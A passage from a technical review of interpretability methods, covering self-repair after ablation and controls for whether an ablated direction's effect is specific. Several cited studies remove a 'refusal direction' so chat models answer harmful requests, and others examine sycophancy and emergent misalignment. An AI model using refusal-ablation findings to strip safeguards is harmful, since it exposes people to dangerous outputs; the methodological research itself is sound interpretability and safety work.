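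The illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe is less likely with directional ablation. DAS found the planted pathways because it searches for directions that affect the output, whereas researchers usually find the direction to ablate with a difference in means or a probe, neither of which optimizes for that effect. Ablation also usually takes place in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found no direction that all later components ignore. However, a researcher who tries many layers and keeps the direction with the strongest effect is partly selecting for effect on the output, as DAS does.

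Projecting out a direction at every layer adds a risk that none of these studies measured, because every layer then receives an edited activation. Removing even an irrelevant direction can disturb the computation. In Jalal-Kamali's random-direction control, the text of 42 of 50 answers changed, although the rate of clarifying questions hardly did. Removing a direction that varies strongly with the prompt can move activations much further than removing a random one.

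An ablation can also produce a misleading null result if it removes the usual route to a behaviour but the unusual activation opens another. The behaviour then survives, and the direction looks unnecessary even though the model normally uses it. Liu and Chen's test could help detect this. After an ablation that leaves refusal intact, a researcher could force the later neurons into the ranges they have when the model refuses without intervention. If refusal then disappears, it may have survived only because of activity that the model does not normally use. For an ablation that makes the model comply, the reference ranges would come from ordinary requests that it already answers. Reference prompts would be hard to choose, because harmless requests differ from harmful ones in topic as well as in the model's response. The test would also miss most abnormal combinations of individually normal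 values.

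## How later layers compensate for an ablation

A behaviour can also survive an ablation because later layers partly compensate for the loss by changing what they add to the residual stream. Researchers call this self-repair. When this happens, a small change in behaviour is poor evidence that the ablated part had a small role.

### Backup heads and copy suppression

The first known case is in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does the Mary-and-John task and found 26 attention heads that account for most of its performance. In the last step, three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers ablated these three, other heads started copying the name. The paper calls these other heads "backup name movers" because they do little of the copying on this task when the model is intact.

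*Conditional Co-Ablation* found that ablating the three name movers reduces the model's lead for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 before the ablation to 1.68 after it. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

To find such backups, the paper ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows once the name movers are removed. This ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.67 for the best ranking based on the intact model. But the method depends on removing the right heads first. When the researchers instead started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score dropped to 0.40.

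Part of the compensation in this task comes from a different source, a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of words the model is about to repeat (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023, *Copy Suppression*). After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text remained.

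In the Mary-and-John task, this head and a similar one lower the score of "Mary", the right answer, because the name movers are predicting it. Ablating the name movers leaves these two heads with less to suppress, so they lower the score by less. McDougall and colleagues compared what each later head contributed before and after the ablation and found that these two accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

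### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and resample-ablated one layer's attention or feed-forward part at a time. They measured how much the logit of the model's preferred next token changed. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

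They compared the direct and total effects of the ablation on this change. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the run without ablation, so it includes only what the ablated part contributes directly to the output. The total effect is the change when later components can change in response, which is what an ordinary ablation measures.

In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation also removes information that later components use. Ablating the attention part of layer 18, for example, made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less after the ablation.

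In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation there was also quite regular. At layer 23, the direct effect of the attention part explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate, since nobody ablates its layers in normal use. Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which rules out one suggested explanation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they have no evidence for this yet.

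### Measuring self-repair

Both of these studies of self-repair used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in ordinary text of the kind models train on, and ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head changes this direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model restored 60% of the loss. If the logit fell by 0.7 instead, self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components worked worse without the head.

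"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" tested models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the model self-repaired after the head was ablated. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model overcorrected and gave the right answer a higher score than it had before the ablation.

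Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a less serious problem for researchers looking for the important parts of a model, because the repair is incomplete. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if an ablation understates their effect by half. But it is harder to show that a component does not matter, because a moderately important component with strong self-repair may look the same as an irrelevant one.

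### Normalisation

Some self-repair needs no response from any later component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final activation by a number *S* that is proportional to the activation's size. An ablation usually makes the activation smaller, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller too, and everything that remains gets scaled up. For a head whose output goes only to the final activation, Rushing and Nanda derive

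change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the change in direct effect is −0.5, and the ablation shrinks the activation by about 2%, so that *S*/*S*′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. By the definition above, self-repair is −0.31 − (−0.5) = 0.19, although no other component's output has changed.

Rushing and Nanda confirmed this in Pythia-160M, where heads in the last layer have no later component that could respond. For one such head, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they capped the percentages at 0 and 100 to avoid extreme values.

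The final normalisation can make the drop in a logit look smaller, but it cannot change which token has the highest logit because, leaving aside constant terms, it multiplies the logits of all tokens by the same factor. If the ablation has already made another first word more likely than "Sorry", the normalisation cannot by itself keep the model refusing.

### Anti-erasure

The late feed-forward parts that lower the preferred token's score produce self-repair in the same way as copy suppression. Suppose an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, so together they add 0.3*x*. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one stops subtracting. The direct effect falls by *x* but the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, and the difference of 0.7*x* counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

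In experiments on Llama 7B and Pythia-160M, a small number of neurons did much of the compensating. When one head in Llama 7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final layer, often made up for a tenth or more of the head's direct effect. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their effects mostly cancelled out.

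In this case the ablation correctly measures the early component's net effect. Once the later component had acted as usual, the early component's signal added only 0.3*x* to the logit, and the ablation lowered the logit by that amount. The direct effect overstates the contribution. A backup head is different because the ablated component did supply the signal, and the backup supplies a replacement only when that component is absent.

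In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated these contributions in the Mary-and-John task. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 of this by subtracting less, and all other heads and feed-forward parts contributed a net 0.51. That leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

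They also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data, ablating enough in each to remove a direct contribution of 0.5. The smallest model (410 million parameters) restored 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest (12 billion) restored about 0.12. One reason is that copy suppression normally subtracts about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has less suppression to release. If this trend holds more widely, ablations in large models understate a component's role by less than the work on GPT-2 small suggests. But the study covers only one kind of sentence, and the trend may not extend to the chat models in refusal experiments, which have up to 72 billion parameters and were trained very differently.

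### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one. They think most of what looks like compensation comes from links between components that are always active, and that an ablation only makes these links visible.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then changed the core's activation by controlled amounts and measured how later parts of the model responded.

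They place each change on their dose scale, where 1 is the ordinary run and −1 is a swap with the other statement:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

*v* is the inserted value, *m* is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements of a pair, and Δ is the core's activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. Suppose the core's activation is 12 on a true statement and 8 on its false partner. For the true statement, *m* = 10 and Δ = −4, so inserting 10 gives a dose of 0 and removes the difference between the statements.

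Zero ablation gives a dose of −5 for the true statement and +5 for the false one, so it reverses the first signal and exaggerates the second. The dose from mean ablation is closer to 0 on average but can still be far from 0 for individual pairs. If a pair's activations are 12 and 11 and the overall mean is 10, the dose for the first statement is 2(11.5 − 10)/(−1) = −3. When Ahmad and colleagues applied this to two of GPT-2 small's name mover heads, mean ablation gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of pairs at one head and 8% at the other.

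Within this range, they find that a later component's contribution to the right verdict follows

E = own + γλ

The term "own" is the part of the later component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the contribution follows the core's signal. E at a given dose is how much the model's lead for the right answer falls when the later component's activation is replaced with its value on the other statement. A component with negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with positive γ is called a relay.

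For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, own is −0.195 and γ is −0.653. At a dose of 1, the ordinary run, it contributes −0.195 − 0.653 = −0.85, which pushes against the right verdict. At a dose of 0, the closest equivalent to deleting the core's signal, it still pushes against the right verdict, but only by 0.20. At a dose of −1, the core's signal favors the wrong verdict, and because the neuron opposes that signal, it contributes +0.46 toward the right one.

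Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, each the fixed vector that a neuron or part of a head writes to the residual stream. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. How strongly a direction responds can be partly predicted from the model's weights alone. γ tends to be larger when the vector the core writes aligns more closely with the vector the later unit reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This is good evidence that the links exist before any ablation. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads they could test follow the law, all with negative γ. The copy-suppression head has the strongest response, at −0.89, seven times that of the next head.

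The evidence that the response is exactly linear is weaker. A direction counts among the 68 if its slope reliably differs from zero, whether or not the response is linear. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted 65 to 91% of the variation at two intermediate doses, but a curve predicted those points considerably better. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test does not establish a straight line specifically. It does show that the response is gradual, which is evidence against a backup that stays off until the main component fails.

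A negative γ also doesn't always mean that a component opposes the core's verdict in the ordinary run. One direction in a Mistral attention head has an own value of 0.302 and a γ of −0.083. Its contribution is 0.22 in the ordinary run and 0.30 at a dose of 0, so it already supports the right verdict, and does so more strongly when the core's signal disappears. This is closer to a backup than to opposition that the ablation releases. The backup name movers also made a positive contribution before the ablation and a larger one after it. The law covers both patterns, but the claim that compensation is released opposition fits only one. The main results also come from a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose which directions to test by whether those directions promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

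### Two estimates for normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues also calculate that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This result is not directly comparable with the figure of 30% because the two studies measured different things.

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replace a whole attention head's output with its output on unrelated text | Move one or two neurons towards or past their value on the opposite statement |
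| Prompts | Ordinary text, at tokens where the head matters most | True-or-false questions |
| What the percentage is a share of | The ablated head's direct effect | The change in a later neuron's contribution |
| Estimate | Around 30% | At most 4.5% |

The type of intervention probably matters most. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the activation, so normalisation scales up the rest. A swap replaces the output with another value, which at large doses is bigger than the original, so the activation can grow. Ahmad and colleagues say that their estimate does not carry over to deletions. The different denominators matter too. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair.

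Directional ablation is a deletion in this sense, because projecting out a direction shortens the activation unless its component along that direction is already zero. Rushing and Nanda's setting is therefore more relevant. The effect should be small when the direction accounts for little of the activation's length, and should grow with that share.

### Self-repair after ablating a direction

These studies ablated heads, layers and neurons. None of them projected a concept out of the residual stream, and McGrath and colleagues list self-repair for features as an open question. But both kinds of ablation change the activations that later layers receive, and there is no obvious reason why those layers would compensate only when a head is removed.

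Whether directional ablation prevents compensation depends on where the later layers write it. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 2, and the score is the sum of the components along *r* and a perpendicular direction *s*. On a harmful request, the components are 4 along *r* and 0 along *s*. A researcher projects out *r* at layer 10, and a head at layer 15 compensates by adding 3.

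| Where the head writes | *r* ablated at layer 10 only | *r* ablated at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Along *r* | Score 3, the model refuses | Score 0, the model complies |
| Along *s* | Score 3, the model refuses | Score 3, the model refuses |

Ablating a direction at every layer stops later components from writing it again, but it does not remove a backup at right angles to that direction. Such a backup does not have to represent the concept. The backup name movers raise the score of the right name, and a later head could likewise raise the score of "Sorry" directly. If ablation at every layer has no effect, later components may still have compensated through such a backup, though not by rewriting the ablated direction.

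Ablating a refusal direction at a single layer generally has a weaker effect than ablating it at every layer, and the effect depends heavily on the layer. But refusal need not depend on any one layer, even the one where a single ablation works best. Researchers can leave that layer alone, ablate each remaining layer's own refusal direction, and still remove almost all refusals.

This pattern alone does not show self-repair, though, which requires later layers to write something different because of the ablation. Later layers may compute harmfulness from other token positions and write it along *r* with or without the ablation at layer 10. That would be ordinary redundancy, as in an OR gate.

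Rushing and Nanda's subtraction can separate self-repair from what later layers would have added anyway, if it is applied to the component along *r* instead of the logit. Suppose the component is normally 6 at layer 10 and 10 at layer 20, so the layers in between add 4. Ablating at layer 10 removes 6. If the component is then 4 at layer 20, it has fallen by 6 there too, and there is no self-repair. If it is 7, it has fallen by only 3, and self-repair is −3 − (−6) = 3, because the layers in between have added 7 instead of 4. In BERT, later layers recovered much of the part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues had removed early on, but that result does not show how much of it those layers would have added anyway.

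Self-repair matters mainly when a behaviour survives ablation or changes only a little. When ablation at every layer removes the behaviour, as it does for refusal in many models, any compensation was too weak to preserve it, so self-repair is not a reason to doubt the result.

### Freezing later components

A researcher can test whether self-repair is hiding an effect by ablating a component and holding later ones at the values they had in the ordinary run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this in GPT-2 small. With the name movers ablated, freezing the known backups reduced the model's lead for the right name by another 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that the paper's method had picked out reduced it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

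Gupta and colleagues froze backup heads and copy-suppression heads in the Pythia models. The table shows how much the model's lead for the right name fell, in logits.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with nothing frozen | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and copy suppression frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
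| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the lead grows slightly after an ordinary ablation, as if the ablated heads did nothing useful. When Gupta and colleagues freeze both kinds of response, the lead falls by about as much as the heads had directly contributed. In the other two models, it falls by more. The ablation may also have harmed later components that they did not freeze, or the frozen values may have fitted badly with the rest of the activation.

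An ordinary ablation tests whether the model can still produce the behaviour without the component when later layers are free to respond to the loss. Freezing measures what the component was contributing while the others worked as usual. The 410M model can do without these heads, although they normally supply a substantial part of its lead. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs the ordinary ablation, and someone who wants to explain how the model normally produces it needs freezing.

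Freezing every component after the ablation leaves only the direct effect, which makes it a bad test for most concept directions. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work by passing information to later layers. A harmfulness direction in the middle of a model probably works in much the same way. If all later components were frozen, they would keep producing the output they had computed from the original activation, and the model would still refuse even if its refusals depended entirely on that direction.

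To measure a direction's normal effect, the researcher has to freeze the components that compensate for the ablation and let the ones that carry that effect change. This requires knowing which components do which, and one attention head may do both. Researchers had already mapped the circuit for the Mary-and-John task, but they rarely have such a map for refusal.

Freezing is also harder because a refusal is longer than one token. The frozen values come from running the intact model on the same text, but once the ablated model writes "Sure" where the intact model wrote "Sorry", the two texts differ. The researcher can run the intact model on the new text and take the frozen values from that run, but the new text contains an answer the intact model would not have given. Freezing therefore works best on the first token of the answer, because both runs have processed only the prompt at that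 point.

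## Whether the effect is specific to the ablated direction

Self-repair can make a direction look less important than it is. Researchers can also overestimate a direction's importance if they attribute a change in behaviour to the loss of the concept they had in mind when something else caused it. The direction may partly track something else, or almost any edit of that size might have changed the behaviour.

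### Reading and writing directions

The direction that best predicts a concept from the activations often differs from the one along which the model writes it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the first the filter and the second the pattern, terms Haufe and colleagues used in 2014 for the same problem in brain imaging. The filter, such as a least-squares probe, gives the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation. The pattern, which is the difference in means, gives the best linear prediction of the activation from the concept.

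When noise is correlated across entries of an activation, the best linear probe for a concept can point in a different direction from the one along which the model writes the concept. Suppose the activation is (*y* + *u*, *u*), where *y* is the concept and *u* is unrelated to it. The model writes *y* along (1, 0), but the first entry also contains the noise *u*. Subtracting the second entry removes that noise, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). The probe gives the second entry as much weight as the first, even though the second entry alone has no information about *y*.

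| Direction projected out | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | (*y* + *u*, *u*) |
| Filter, (0.71, −0.71) | (*u* + *y*/2, *u* + *y*/2) |
| Pattern, (1, 0) | (0, *u*) |

Projecting out the filter leaves half of *y* in the first entry and moves the other half to the second. A later unit that reads only the second entry did not depend on *y* before the ablation but does afterwards, so behaviour can change even if the model never used *y*. Projecting out the pattern removes *y* completely.

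A probe's pattern is its weights multiplied by the covariance matrix of the activations. If *y* is 0 or 1 equally often and *u* has a variance of 1, the matrix has rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0), which points along (1, 0). *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found the same in simulated two-dimensional data: the pattern matched the true concept direction, while the filter (the probe's weights) deviated from it.

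The difference in means also depends less on which examples the researcher uses than a probe or regression direction does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times, leaving out different questions each time. The two least similar versions had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means. When Jalal-Kamali fitted directions on two halves of the same 100 prompts, the similarity between the two halves' directions was 0.82 for the difference in means and 0.29 for a regression direction.

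But the difference in means doesn't isolate the intended feature when the classes also differ on average in another. Suppose the first entry tracks harmfulness and the second tracks formality, and that harmful requests average (1, 3) while harmless ones average (0, 0). The difference in means then points mostly along formality. Projecting it out turns (1, 3) into (0, 0), but a harmful request in casual language, (1, 0), becomes (0.9, −0.3) and keeps 90% of its harmfulness signal. A formal but harmless request, (0, 3), becomes (−0.9, 0.3).

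Experiments in April 2026 compared difference-in-means and regression directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, both kinds of direction detected the behaviour, and steering along either changed it. Ablation had less consistent effects. In Llama 3, ablating either direction reduced refusal, but only ablating the difference in means reduced sycophancy. In Gemma 2, ablating the regression direction reduced refusal, while ablating the difference in means raised it by 3 percentage points.

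A confound like formality probably explains the Gemma result. Removing the strongest source of variation within the classes and then recomputing the difference turned the 3-point rise into a 17-point fall. The same correction slightly weakened the refusal direction in Llama 3, so it isn't a safe default either. Since both fitting methods can fail, evidence that an effect is specific has to come mainly from controls.

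### Random directions

The most common control is to ablate a random direction in the same way, which tests whether any edit would disturb the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali's random ablation reworded most answers but hardly affected the number of clarifying questions. This is more convincing than a control that leaves the text unchanged, because it shows that the behaviour can persist when the wording changes. Ablating the fitted direction also changed answers almost entirely one way. In the first half of the data, 14 answers stopped being clarifying questions and 2 became clarifying questions. In the second half, the counts were 18 and 0.

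Some behaviours are much easier to disrupt. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced chat models to begin their answers to harmful requests with compliant text, then asked whether they had meant to say it. Qwen3-14B answered yes for 12.7% of the forced answers and about 87% of its ordinary ones. Removing the refusal direction from the weights of six models nearly eliminated the gap between forced and ordinary answers.

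However, removing random directions usually narrowed the gap too, and in Qwen3-14B ten random directions did so about as much as the refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is sufficient to account for the ability but is not its only mediator. The Qwen3-14B results better support the weaker conclusion that the ability is easy to disrupt, and they give no reason to think that the refusal direction has a special role in it.

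### Matching the size of the edit

A random direction can also be too easy a comparison. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, projected out a direction for how positive or negative a text is. Accuracy at classifying sentiment fell by 5.5 points in Llama 3 8B and by 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while projecting out random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average. Radwan describes the random directions as equally large, but the size of the edit depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction, not on the length of the vector.

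A random direction usually accounts for little of the variance in a model's activations. In five sets of activations, *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that a learned direction accounted for 1.63 to 4.82% of the total variance, while random directions accounted for 0.049 to 0.259% on average. The learned direction accounted for more than any of 500 random ones. So an ordinary random control can't show whether removing any direction with as much variance as the learned one would have had the same effect.

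In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by matching the amount removed. They studied models trained on both text and images, took the difference between the average representations of text and of images, and projected it out while the models solved problems stated only in words. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on navigation problems and rose by 5.6 on logical expressions. They measured selectivity by subtracting the navigation change from the logic change, which gives 5.6 − (−27.6) = 33.2 points.

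Zhang and colleagues compared ablating the text-image direction in the first eight layers with ablating random directions that removed as much of the activation. The text-image direction had a selectivity of 15.2, while the random directions averaged −1.9, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The size of the edit is therefore unlikely to explain the effect. However, the main experiment gives a selectivity of 32.0 for the same layers, so the strength of the effect is less certain than its existence.

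The evidence that an effect is specific to the ablated direction is even stronger if a larger control edit has less effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions wrongly with "True" or "False". Projecting out a truth direction at one layer flipped 18.1% of its answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to find which parts of the direction mattered. Removing 16 features that both aligned with the direction and strongly affected the output flipped 12.1% of answers, two thirds of the full effect. Removing 16 random features flipped 0.7%.

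The random features are a weak control, because most of an autoencoder's features are inactive on any given input and removing them changes almost nothing. A stronger comparison uses the 16 features that aligned best with the direction, regardless of their effect on the output. Removing these took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the effective set, but flipped only about half as many answers, so the effective set's larger effect can't be due to a larger edit.

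Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad advice, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Projecting out a small subspace throughout training cut the rate of these answers from 27.7% to 0%, while projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. Nadaf acknowledges that the two subspaces were not matched for how much of the residual stream they carry.

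### Directions that should do nothing

A direction that failed validation can serve as a negative control. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked models factual questions and then objected to their correct answers. They fitted a direction to separate cases where the model gave in from cases where it didn't. They accepted the direction only if it reached an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out questions and beat directions fitted to shuffled labels.

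| Model | AUROC | Change in rate of giving in | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (pass) | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 (pass) | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Aamir and Bin Adil say that the failed direction has no effect, and infer that the ablation in Qwen2.5-7B removed a specific mechanism. But the interval for the failed direction includes −4.8 points, so ablating that direction could be just as effective. The two estimates differ by only 2.7 points, about one standard error. The failed direction also comes from a smaller model, which may respond differently to damage. The result for Llama excludes a fall of 4.8 points, but Llama is also a different model from Qwen2.5-7B.

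A negative control in the same model is better. One option is to fit a direction to shuffled labels, as *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* did. Another is to split harmless prompts into two arbitrary groups and take the difference in means, as *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* did with Qwen2.5-Omni. That paper measured the margin between the scores of words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. Ablating the refusal direction at layer 16 lowered this margin by 7.10. Ablating random directions changed it by at most 0.02, and ablating the eight directions from harmless prompts changed it by 0.47 on average and 1.89 at most.

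These controls are more demanding than random directions because differences between real prompts tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. They matter here because the harmless prompts in the main experiment came from templates, while the harmful ones had natural phrasing. Refitting the direction with naturally phrased harmless prompts reduced its effect from 7.10 to 1.79, slightly less than the largest of the eight controls. Much of the original effect may therefore come from the form of the prompts.

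A researcher who suspects a particular confound can remove it from the direction before ablating. Nadaf's subspace overlapped with a direction for the model's usual assistant persona (cosine similarity 0.565), so the projection might have worked by disrupting that persona. Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the training, and the rate of harmful answers was still 0%.

### Unrelated tasks

Testing the ablated model on other tasks can show whether the ablation caused general damage, but the result depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. In several of Zhang and colleagues' models, spatial reasoning got worse while scores on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. In BAGEL, another of their models, the ablation looked selective by 16.8 points when they compared spatial problems with symbolic ones. But the same ablation also lowered accuracy by 53.6 points on school mathematics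 and by 25.2 points on a logic test.

Accuracy on a control task can also hold up after ablation because the task is easier, or because the model was already guessing and its accuracy had little room to fall. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each task's original accuracy, and in six of seven models ablation still did more damage on tasks that required more spatial imagery. They call their result a double dissociation, but in neuropsychology that term usually requires a second lesion with the opposite effect. The equivalent here would be a direction whose removal harms logic but not navigation. Finding one would be strong evidence that the spatial tasks aren't just easier to disrupt.

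Researchers also check that the output is still well formed. In an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, every answer after ablation was still "True" or "False". Of 90 answers that flipped when they removed the 16 effective features, 86 went from "True" to "False". This consistency makes random damage unlikely, and they take it as evidence that the features control the answer. But an edit that pushed the model towards "False" on every statement would produce the same pattern. The features clearly influence the answer, but this test doesn't show that they do so by representing which statements are true.

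### Restoring the removed component

In a rescue experiment, the researcher puts back what the ablation removed and checks whether the behaviour returns. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* measures recovery as

recovery = (restored margin − ablated margin) / (original margin − ablated margin)

In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablation lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. On average, restoring the ablated component recovered 0.95 of the lost margin, compared with 0.00 when the researchers restored a component along a random direction.

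The behaviour was bound to return, because adding the same number back at the same place almost recreates the original activation. The experiment is still somewhat informative, because the ablation also rescaled the activation to keep its length, and the restored number came from the last token but went into every position. The high recovery therefore suggests that the rescaling did little harm and that the values at earlier positions hardly mattered. It doesn't show that the component represents harmfulness, since restoring a component that represented a confound would work just as well.

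A rescue is stronger evidence if the restored signal isn't simply a copy of what was removed. Zhang and colleagues ablated their direction at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B and added a signal of preset strength along it at layer 6. This recovered 8.0 of the 27.6 points of accuracy that the ablation had removed on navigation. They found no such recovery at layers 20 and 21, but there was nothing to recover because ablating at layer 20 had not lowered accuracy.

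A rescue also needs its own control tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tried to compensate for an ablation in BAGEL by amplifying a different subspace, spatial accuracy rose by 6.9 points, but accuracy on the control tasks also rose by 5.1 points, so the amplification seems to have helped the model in general.

The outcome measure also matters. The audio study restored a margin at the first token, but this does not necessarily restore the refusal, because similar changes in that margin can have very different effects on the full answer. Ablation turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA.

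### Directions chosen for their effect

Researchers often try many directions and keep the one that works best. Nguyen and colleagues computed a candidate direction for each layer and token position. They chose the one whose ablation made the model answer the largest number of harmful requests, as long as the model's other predictions didn't change too much. This is a sensible way to find an effective intervention, but it exaggerates the effect on the prompts used to choose the direction.

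Suppose 100 independent candidate directions have no effect on the behaviour, and chance variation in the measured effect has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best candidate will appear to reduce the behaviour by about 10 points on average. Comparing it with one random direction would make this look like a real effect. A fair test would either measure the best candidate's effect on new prompts or compare it with the best of 100 random directions.

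Aamir and Bin Adil used the second approach when they looked for a capitulation signal in individual attention heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of 336 heads had an AUROC of 0.677, higher than the 0.632 for the residual stream direction. They then shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the best head's AUROC each time. In 5% of the shuffles it was above 0.678, so the original result was not significant at the 5% level.

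The test prompts should differ from the fitting prompts in any feature that could confound the result. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* left out four categories of harm, including drugs and fraud, when fitting its direction, so the direction could not succeed just by tracking the topics in the training set. Swapping the halves, as Jalal-Kamali does, guards against a lucky split but not against a confound that both halves share. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of their statements and tested them on the rest, the effective features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features chosen only for their alignment with the probe. This gap was smaller than in the main comparison.

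A held-out result can also be weaker evidence when it follows repeated failed attempts. In Chameleon-30B, the original text-image direction had no effect at any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. Zhang and colleagues then tried a direction that separated navigation problems from logic problems. Its selectivity on held-out prompts was 6.3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 12.4), which would be weak evidence even without the earlier attempts. A text-image direction recomputed from real images had a much larger effect, 33.2 points.

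Testing on held-out prompts doesn't rule out the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted, because an intervention that works through an abnormal state can work just as reliably on new prompts. A researcher who selects directions by their effect therefore needs to test for such pathways as well as test on held-out prompts.

### Side effects

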